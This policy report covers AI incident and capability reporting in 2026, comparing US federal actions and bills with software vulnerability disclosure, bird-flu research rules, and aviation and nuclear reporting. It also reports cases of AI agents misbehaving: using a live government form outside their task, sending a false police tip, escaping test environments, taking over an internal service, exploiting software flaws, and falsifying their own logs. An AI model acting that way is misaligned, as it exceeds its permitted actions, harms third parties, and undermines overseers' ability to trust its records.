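In June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. With access, officials could test a model themselves to get the information in a capability report, and so depend less on what the developer chooses to tell them. Thirty days would be a large improvement on the four days Britain's AI Security Institute had with GPT-6.2 Astra. But 30 days is the maximum, and because the period is counted back from release, a company could keep an internal model to itself for as long as it liked.

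On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. The department's main authority for such controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require a licence before certain technology goes abroad or to foreign nationals. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6.

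The withdrawal was the only federal step in 2026 that a company clearly could not refuse. It did not require companies to report anything, but it probably affected how they interpreted every later request, including those that carried no penalty.

### The September accord

On 29 September the White House published an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though Amazon has signed the EU's code of practice.

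The accord is voluntary and deals with internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Its four commitments concern how a company supervises its own models. An auditor might well find an incident that the company had not reported, but agreeing to audits is not a promise to report incidents. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

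Trump has called the accord "morally binding". It might have slightly more legal weight than that suggests, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies whose public promises mislead consumers. But such a case would come long after the event and would be hard to base on a promise about board meetings.

### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

The administration's tone changed within two weeks. Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August. The model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form, but when that copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live government website and used it instead. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, that officials processed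 none of the applications, and that the department said nobody had compromised its systems.

The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, responded by telling developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to remedy any harm quickly. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Force's leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The leaders did not say what would happen to a company that delayed.

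A rule that requires companies to disclose incidents "immediately" also has to specify when that duty begins. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained of a delay of about two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew anything had happened. A company could disclose an incident as soon as it learned of it and still cause a similar delay, unless the rule also required it to look for incidents. OpenAI was slow to notice the Medicare breach and then slow to tell Australia about it.

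At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a process for companies to report incidents. Stan describes it as an early warning system for breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The Force agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. According to a White House account, nobody at the meeting discussed new laws or rules.

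The reporting process was still being designed when companies were instructed to report at once. Putting a defence official in charge makes sense if the main worry is foreign spies or attacks on the military. It is less obvious that the same official should receive reports about a hijacked wiki or a visa form.

### What the three agencies mean by an incident

The day after the meeting, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments where developers test models.

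NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards can be implicit, but they must be meant to set the task's limits or keep people in charge of it. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. An incident counts whether it happens during development, testing or use, and even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one.

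The federal definition is far broader than California's. It requires no injury, deception of the developer or risk of catastrophe, and a company can usually tell quite early whether its agents have left their assigned task. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal service in July 2026 was a near miss in ordinary language, but under the federal definition it was a full control incident. A near miss would be milder, such as engineers finding an open route from a test environment to the internet before any agent had used it.

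The definition of a control incident leaves out misuse. The spies who used Claude in 2025 told it what to do, so their campaign was not a control incident, regardless of the damage it did. According to NIST, NSA and CISA, an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as the attack on Hugging Face was. The visa applications were a control incident but not a conventional intrusion. The Force's demand is wider and includes hacks and jailbreaks, and Michael's process will presumably have to cover both kinds of event.

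Deciding which actions are "significant" is harder. The agencies leave severity scores to future work and advise each organisation to set its own criteria in the meantime. Similar companies could then file very different numbers of reports, and a cautious company would look more accident-prone than a careless one. Johnson writes that many of the developers' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer. If all of them were significant, the agencies would have a great many reports to review.

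The last three practices, which concern reporting, are for companies to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly, in that order. Listing affected parties first is sensible because a victim may still have an unpatched flaw. Hoefer adds that the document creates channels for reporting near misses as well as incidents to NIST, the NSA and CISA. Companies should also set up a way to receive reports from outsiders. OpenAI might have heard sooner about its agents' edits to the German wiki if somebody who noticed them had known where to report them.

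To inform its reports, a company should also preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what its agents did and find the root cause. Tamper-resistant logs seem more important after the Hugging Face attack, in which some agents falsified their records. The agencies also want a company to check and strengthen its containment before restarting its agents. OpenAI's agents escaped again soon after it restarted its tests in July. Johnson notes a further recommendation that senior executives, once they know the risks, take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

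These practices are not binding, but they are useful to legislators because they include a definition that a company can apply before it has finished its investigation. The state laws lack such a definition.

### The December deadlines

On 3 December the six signatories of the accord agreed on dates for carrying it out. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

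Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting gave the agreement more weight. The deadlines do make it easier to see when a company has failed to comply, for example by not having an auditor on 1 January. But two months after the Force demanded immediate disclosure, none of the five deadlines was for reporting an incident or a capability, or for telling a victim about a break-in.

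### Bills that would create a duty

Three bills in Congress would replace much of this with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so a developer would still have to report to California.

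All three proposals mainly cover information about what models can do, but they would deliver it in different ways. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organisations to check the models, so a private verifier might learn of a new hacking capability before any official did.

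The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. That would close the gap left by the June order and the EU's code, which are both tied to release. With evaluators on site, the government might have heard about Astra at about the same time as OpenAI's own managers, without waiting for a report. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which gives companies a reason to prevent break-ins but also to be careful about what they write down.

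Other proposals deal more directly with incidents. One would have developers report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Another, reported by CyberScoop, would create a federal body to investigate hacks carried out by AI.

It is unclear whether any of these bills will pass. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three main bills with sponsors from both parties, and so far only one of its sponsors is a Republican. Hashim and colleagues note that even if it passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately.

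### Is this already a licensing system?

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system for AI in practice. Developers offer their strongest models for testing before release. If officials object, they can ask for a limited release, as they did with GPT-5.6, or use export controls, as they did with Anthropic. Hashim and colleagues similarly describe the MONITOR Act's licences as formalising the administration's current approach.

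The administration's June order expressly rules out a licensing requirement, and no law punishes a company merely for refusing to hand over a model early. Export controls are authorized by statute, but they are meant to restrict foreign access, and the government has used them in this way against one company for less than three weeks. A licensing system would normally also have an application form, a published standard and a way to appeal.

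Both descriptions seem partly right. The law does not require a general licence, and a small developer could probably release a model without speaking to the federal government. But the events of June made refusal look risky for the largest American companies, and they have little reason to test whether the request is really optional.

If a statute governed testing, companies would know which test results to submit, and outsiders would know roughly what information the government had. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. A company that runs a power grid therefore cannot tell whether officials would pass on a warning about a model like Astra, or whether they have tested the model on the kind of software the grid uses. The threat of withdrawal encourages developers to cooperate, but it also gives them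 another reason not to look for problems.

### The case for staying voluntary while officials learn

The best argument for waiting is that officials are still working out what they want to know. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report in November on a May meeting with more than 400 participants. Its list of future work includes how to share information about incidents and how to divide responsibility between developers, the companies that deploy their models and users. Those are fairly basic questions for anyone writing a reporting law. A definition drafted in May would also have predated the Hugging Face attack, and might not have covered agents coordinating through a message board. Agencies can also revise guidance faster than a legislature can amend a law.

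Mandatory reporting may also make companies less candid. Hoefer observes that the most useful report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, and that the same report would be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. A company that has a legal duty to report and faces a penalty may send the shortest report its lawyers can defend. Anthropic disclosed the visa episode voluntarily, as no federal statute required it to.

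Officials learn from voluntary reports mostly about the companies that choose to send them. OpenAI chose to delay its report to Australia, and the accord does not cover developers that have not signed it. If companies are most reluctant to report the worst incidents, the government could end up studying a misleading sample.

Waiting to legislate also means a longer delay than it appears to, because federal duties take so long to take effect. Congress passed a law in 2022 to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), the rule to implement it was still awaiting White House review in November 2026, and CISA was adding detail to its existing incident form in the meantime. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in early 2027, most of its measures would begin in the second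 half of 2028. Officials could keep learning from voluntary reports until then, which weakens the case for delaying the law so that they can learn first.

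## How have software security and pathogen research handled the disclosure of dangerous knowledge?

A capability report would contain knowledge that might help an attacker. Software security and pathogen research have long experience with this problem. In software security the dangerous knowledge is a flaw in somebody's code, and in pathogen research it is usually a way to make a pathogen more dangerous. People in both fields have had to decide who should be told first, how long to keep the knowledge secret, and whether to trust a government with it.

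### How coordinated disclosure works

Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in a mail server sends its maker a private report that includes a working example of the attack. The maker reproduces the attack, identifies the vulnerable versions, and releases a fix. Organisations that run the server then install the update, which can take weeks. After a set deadline, the researcher can publish the details even if the maker has done nothing. If the maker never replies, the researcher can turn to a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.

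People who find software flaws set deadlines for making them public because the maker has little reason to hurry a fix while a flaw is secret. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a 90-day deadline in 2014, which became the usual limit.

There is some evidence that the pressure of disclosure leads software makers to fix flaws faster. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that a maker was about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once a flaw was public. The effect of threatening to publish is harder to measure. Project Zero reported that makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. But makers were also getting better at shipping updates, so the deadline may not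 explain the whole drop.

A 90-day wait is safe only if nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime, which used to be a reasonable assumption. Ablon and Bogart (2017) estimated in the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-days within a year.

AI has made software flaws harder to keep secret. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, and that attackers can work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately. The team used to wait another 30 days after a fix before publishing, so that users could install it, but stopped because the delay gave a false sense of secrecy. It now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a fix exists. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days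 in January 2028.

Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a faster cut. From January 2027, the company will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, because a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a maker can ask for 14 more days if it is making progress on a fix, and the target for flaws that attackers are already using is seven days.

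Project Zero consulted software makers before it changed its policy. According to Silvanovich, they warned that suddenly shortening the disclosure deadline would expose users to unfixed flaws and would push engineers to fix Project Zero's reports ahead of more severe ones from other people. Some makers might also decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying, an objection that would apply to a legal deadline too.

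### When a government hears about a flaw

Intelligence agencies also find software flaws, and they may want to keep them secret so they can use them. The US government decides whether to disclose such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which alerts the other agencies within one working day. They have five working days to respond. If they disagree, a board of officials from about ten departments and agencies weighs the danger to people who use the software against the flaw's value for spying, military operations and police work. It also considers the effects on business and foreign relations. The National Security Council oversees the process, as Defense Daily reported.

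The charter favours disclosure, but outsiders can't check how often officials choose it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten that officials had reviewed in earlier years, but did not report how many it kept secret. The process can exclude a flaw if an agency bought it under a contract that forbids sharing the details.

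Keeping a software flaw secret can cause serious harm. The NSA exploited one in Microsoft Windows for years before its attack tool leaked. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to about 150 countries and disrupt Britain's health service. Many victims had not installed the two-month-old fix. Earlier disclosure would have given them more time, though some would probably still not have installed it before the attack.

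Since September 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report security flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them, even if there is no fix yet. The same regulation forbids giving unpublished details of these flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand*, traced how the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including some linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Chinese spies can therefore probably see the reports, but this doesn't show that any particular report led to an attack. Microsoft argued in 2022 that the rule had likely contributed to a rise in Chinese groups' use of zero-days. That is plausible, but the timing is weak evidence because those groups were also becoming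 more skilled.

The ministry seems to want early notice of vulnerabilities. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba found Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, and reported it to the software's maintainers, following the practice of coordinated disclosure. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

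The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires much less. Companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU must report a flaw only if they learn that attackers are exploiting it. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. They must also tell affected users, which California's AI law does not require. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, and an incident can count as severe if it could have caused certain kinds of damage, even if it did not.

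The duty covers only exploited flaws, which makes the reports less tempting to misuse because at least one attacker already knows about each flaw. This limit also excludes most of the flaws that AI companies find, because nobody is known to have exploited them. The Act applies to the product's maker, so an AI company that finds a flaw in a mail server it did not make can report it to the authorities but does not have to.

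*How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, describes an exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" is currently using. A company's own misbehaving agents might not count as a malicious actor. OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw in JFrog's software in July 2026, two months before the duty to report such flaws began.

The reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026, and ENISA opened the reporting platform the same day. According to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026), a company files one report with a national response team, which forwards it to its counterparts wherever the product is available. ENISA normally receives a copy immediately. The first version of the platform accepts reports only through a web form. Later, it will also accept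 voluntary reports, including those about near misses. The duty will not apply to organisations that support open-source software until December 2027.

The platform will hold details of many flaws that have no fix, which makes it an attractive target. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law, lists three grounds on which a national team may delay sharing a report: the information may be too sensitive, a recipient may be unable to keep it secure, or the platform itself may be compromised or out of action. ENISA's first report on trends in the notices is not due until September 2028, so outsiders may not be able to tell for some time whether the system helps.

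### What happened when AI found thousands of flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, instead of putting it on sale. Anthropic reported that in one test the model chained several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. This limited release is probably the closest anyone has come to coordinated disclosure of a whole capability, because defenders could use the model before attackers had anything similar.

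Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and predicted that other developers would soon build equally capable models. By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly by searching their own code. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations.

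Partners had to keep their findings inside the programme until May, when Anthropic let them share them with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, according to Quartz (2026). Lawmakers in Washington had worried that the restrictions would hold back other defenders, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Even under the new rules, a small company that makes mail servers would have had to wait for a partner to look at its code.

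Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The table gives Anthropic's counts for the year to 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without a firm's review | 5,087 |
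| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the models' findings that they reviewed. But maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and nobody had reviewed or reported roughly 28,000 possible flaws. One published finding closely resembles the mail-server example. It was a flaw in Exim, a widely used mail server, that could let an attacker run code.

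The low number of fixes is hard to interpret. Some reports were only days old, and 3,225 reports had gone to maintainers without an outside firm's review, so they may include false alarms. Maintainers can also fix a flaw without announcing it. The totals have also needed correcting before. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* notes that three of November's totals were lower than October's, mainly because many reports had turned out to be duplicates.

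Still, maintainers were struggling. As of May, they had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes, and they were also receiving a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people. Companies fixing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, customers of one Anthropic tool used a weaker, publicly available model to fix over 2,100 flaws.

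The new deadlines will make this harder. Anthropic had reported an average of seven or eight flaws to each of 680 projects. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix, so a volunteer who fixed eight of them one at a time would need about 16 weeks. Only the first two fixes would meet a 30-day deadline. In practice, maintainers can work on several flaws at once, and Anthropic tries to agree on a manageable pace before it sends many reports to one project. But if the pace is slow enough for the maintainer, many of the flaws have to wait, and another model could find them in the meantime.

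Anthropic did not always enforce its old 90-day deadline either. In November, it said that some serious flaws had passed the deadline without being published, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. This was probably better for users than publishing many unfixed flaws at once, but a deadline that the finder often extends puts less pressure on software makers.

In June 2026 the Linux Foundation and about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a shared team that handles security reports for critical open-source projects, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Anthropic also sends maintainers a suggested fix where it can.

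Outsiders can't easily check a company's claims about flaws that are still secret. Anthropic's partial solution is to publish a hash of each finding, which is a short fingerprint computed from the full report. When the report comes out, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text has not changed. The hashes don't show how many flaws maintainers have fixed. VulnCheck, a security company, could find only 27 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public record nearly three weeks after the record opened, although Anthropic had claimed 88 security advisories. AI developers could also use hashes for capability reports. A developer that published a hash of its test results could later prove that it had those results by that date.

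### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

In December 2011, the US government's biosecurity advisers recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the teams' conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The advisers feared the papers would help somebody start a pandemic, deliberately or by accident. Opponents replied that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses. The recommendation was also hard to carry out, because nobody had a system for giving the full papers only to people with a good reason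 to see them.

Experts convened by the World Health Organization favoured full publication in February 2012. The American advisers changed their minds in March after reading revised versions, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full that year. These decisions came late, after the experiments were finished, Fouchier had described his results at a conference, and other scientists had received drafts.

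### Rules for dangerous biology

In March 2012 the US government began requiring federal agencies to review the projects they funded for dual-use research of concern, which is research whose results somebody could easily misuse to do serious harm. A project qualified if it involved one of 15 listed germs and toxins and could reasonably be expected to have one of seven effects, such as making a germ spread more easily or resist treatment. A further policy in 2014 made universities and other institutions responsible for identifying such projects.

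A list of germs is easy to apply, because a laboratory knows whether it is working with anthrax, but it leaves gaps. The American list of 15 included no coronaviruses. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by post. The work showed that somebody might be able to recreate smallpox in a similar way, yet horsepox was not on the American list, and the project was privately funded and took place outside the United States. A list of AI capabilities could similarly miss a dangerous skill that its drafters had not thought of.

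The government issued a broader policy in May 2024. It covered many more pathogens and added a category for work expected to create a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, even if the starting pathogen was not on a list. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025 but, like Biden's AI order, had no statute to protect it. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and paused federal funding for some dangerous experiments. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

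The government could enforce these policies largely because an institution that broke them could lose its federal research funding. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so a similar rule for them would need a different penalty.

### Where the comparisons fail

Coordinated disclosure works because maintainers can fix a flaw before it is published, which limits the harm publication does. A capability report has no equivalent fix, because Astra can keep searching for new flaws after maintainers repair the ones it has found. OpenAI can add safeguards to Astra, but they would not help if thieves stole the model or a rival released a similar one without safeguards.

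A rule requiring a government to keep a capability secret therefore needs an end point other than a fix, such as the model's release or the date when other developers are likely to catch up. The AI Security Institute roughly estimates that open-weight models lag by five months, which suggests that such a secret would not be worth keeping for long.

Defenders might instead be able to remove the danger by using the model to find and fix the important flaws before attackers get a similar one. Mozilla's experience is encouraging, and if most software makers could do the same, a few months' warning might help almost as much as a fix. But the open-source figures suggest that many projects could not keep up, and programmers keep introducing new flaws. A stronger model might also find flaws that the previous one missed.

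A capability report is safer in one respect than a vulnerability report or a bird flu paper, because stating that a model can break into well-defended mail servers doesn't explain how to do it. The biosecurity advisers tried to separate the H5N1 findings from the methods, but other scientists needed the methods to check and build on the work. A power company, by contrast, can prepare for better attacks without seeing one. A capability report might still encourage rivals to build the same capability.

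The evidence behind a report of an AI capability is harder to share and check than the evidence for a software flaw. A mail server's maker can test a reported flaw on its own copy of the software. To test a claim about an internal model, a government would need access to the model, or transcripts that might contain working attacks. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which based its proposal loosely on vulnerability disclosure, assumed that suitable tests would exist. Until such tests exist, it would make sense to send a short summary to many defenders and the evidence to only a few trusted testers. China's rule is a reminder that those testers might work for, or share information with, people who carry out attacks.

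It is also less clear who should receive a capability report. A flaw in a mail server concerns the server's maker first and then its users, and the EU's platform can forward reports to the countries where the product is available. A model that can attack many kinds of software concerns far more organisations, most of which have never dealt with an AI developer. Somebody would have to decide in advance which of them to tell and what to tell each one. Nobody had made those arrangements before the bird flu papers were written, so officials had to choose between publishing everything and withholding details from people who needed them.

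## How do other sectors make people report accidents and breaches?

Airlines, nuclear plants, drug makers and banks have had to report incidents for decades. Researchers and auditors have had time to study what people report, what they leave out and what the authorities do with the reports. Nobody can do this yet for the AI laws. The table lists the main reporting triggers and deadlines. All the rules in it are American except NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity.

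| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation accidents | Death, serious injury, substantial damage to an aircraft, or a listed serious incident such as a fire in flight | Immediately, with a written report on an accident within 10 days | National Transportation Safety Board |
| Confidential aviation reports | Any unsafe event or hazard | None, but 10 days to qualify for immunity | NASA |
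| Nuclear power, first notice | Listed plant conditions | 1, 4 or 8 hours | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Nuclear power, written report | Many of the same conditions, and some others | 60 days | The same |
| Medicines on sale | A side effect that is both serious and unexpected | 15 days | Food and Drug Administration |
| Medicines in trials | A suspected side effect that is both serious and unexpected | 15 days, or 7 if it is fatal or life-threatening | The same |
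| Medical devices | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again | 30 days for the maker, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection | The same |
| Banking | Suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more | 30 days after detection, or 60 if there is no suspect | Financial Crimes Enforcement Network |
| CIRCIA, for critical infrastructure (rule still pending in November 2026) | A serious cyber incident, or payment of a ransom | 72 hours for an incident, 24 for a payment | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
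| NIS2 | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Warning in 24 hours, notice in 72, final report a month after the notice | National response team or regulator |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A cyber incident that a listed company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgement | The public |

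### Aviation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) receives accident notices and investigates crashes but can't fine anyone, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. The duty to notify the NTSB covers accidents and some serious incidents. A second system collects reports of less serious problems, which make up most of what goes wrong in aviation.

That system began after TWA Flight 514 crashed on 1 December 1974. The crew misunderstood an air traffic clearance on the way into Dulles Airport, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

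The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to pay for a reporting system but asked NASA to run it. The FAA recognised that pilots would not trust a system run by an agency that might punish them, for example by suspending their licences, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove everything that could identify the reporter and eventually destroy the original report.

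The immunity is limited, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* quotes the FAA's conditions. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no violations in the previous five years, and must prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of when they should have noticed it. A pilot who drifts to the wrong altitude by mistake would probably qualify, but one who damages the aircraft would not. The immunity therefore mainly covers near misses and small errors, which the authorities gain more from hearing about than from punishing.

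The system received about 400 reports a month at first and about 8,800 a month in 2023 (106,087 in total). In 2025 it averaged 11,000 a month, according to AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025). Few reports lead to an urgent warning. From 2014 to 2023, NASA received about 928,000 reports and listed about 1,560 alerts to airports, the FAA and others, or roughly one for every 600 reports. NASA has no power to order changes, but after one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X on pavement that pilots might mistake for a taxiway.

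The other reports are useful when taken together. NASA says they contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. It doesn't say how many lives they saved, because the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". Flying became much safer over those 50 years, but aircraft, radar and training also improved.

The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety. NASA called the high total in 2023 a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. When reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation fell in 2025, the foundation could not tell whether its members were flying more safely or had stopped reporting. AI regulators will have the same difficulty when they compare developers.

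### Nuclear power

The nuclear industry also missed a warning before the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and did not melt down. In March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators made a similar mistake, and about half of the core melted. After the Davis-Besse incident, an engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged it to warn its customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

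In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required nuclear plants to report 12 types of event within an hour. Amendments from 1983 to 2000 produced the present set of deadlines, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*. As the rule stood in July 2026, a plant had one hour to report an emergency, or a decision to depart from its licensed operating limits to deal with one. It had four hours to report that it was starting a shutdown required by those limits, or that the protection system had shut down a running reactor. It had eight hours to report events such as serious damage to a safety barrier, or a fault that could have stopped the plant from cooling its fuel.

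Most of these triggers are things an operator can see from the control room. If emergency cooling starts unexpectedly, the operator can call the NRC without knowing why it started, whose fault it was or whether anyone will get hurt. The NRC wants the call this early because its ability to respond to a threat depends heavily on how quickly operators notify it, as it explained in 1980. Observable triggers are also easier to enforce, since an inspector can compare the plant's logs with its calls.

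During the event, the plant must also report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood", according to eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. California's AI law does nearly the opposite by requiring a developer to explain in its report why the event qualifies.

Several other details of the nuclear rule would be useful in an AI law:

- A safety system that starts as part of a planned test is not reportable, but one that starts unexpectedly during a test is. The exemption covers what the testers planned, and not everything that happens while they are testing.
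- A fault that could have disabled an essential safety function is reportable even if nothing happened. Many near misses are therefore compulsory reports, although a plant need not report the failure of one component if a working backup was available.
- A plant that plans a news release about a safety event, or tells another government agency about one, must tell the NRC within four hours. The regulator should not have to learn about it from a newspaper.
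- An event remains reportable if the plant discovers it up to three years later.

Some triggers are less clear. Plants must report an "unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades plant safety", which requires an engineer's judgement, and the NRC was still drafting clarifications of that guidance in 2024. To meet a short deadline, plants sometimes report an event and then retract the report if they find that the event didn't qualify. This seems reasonable, as a retraction does much less harm than a missed warning.

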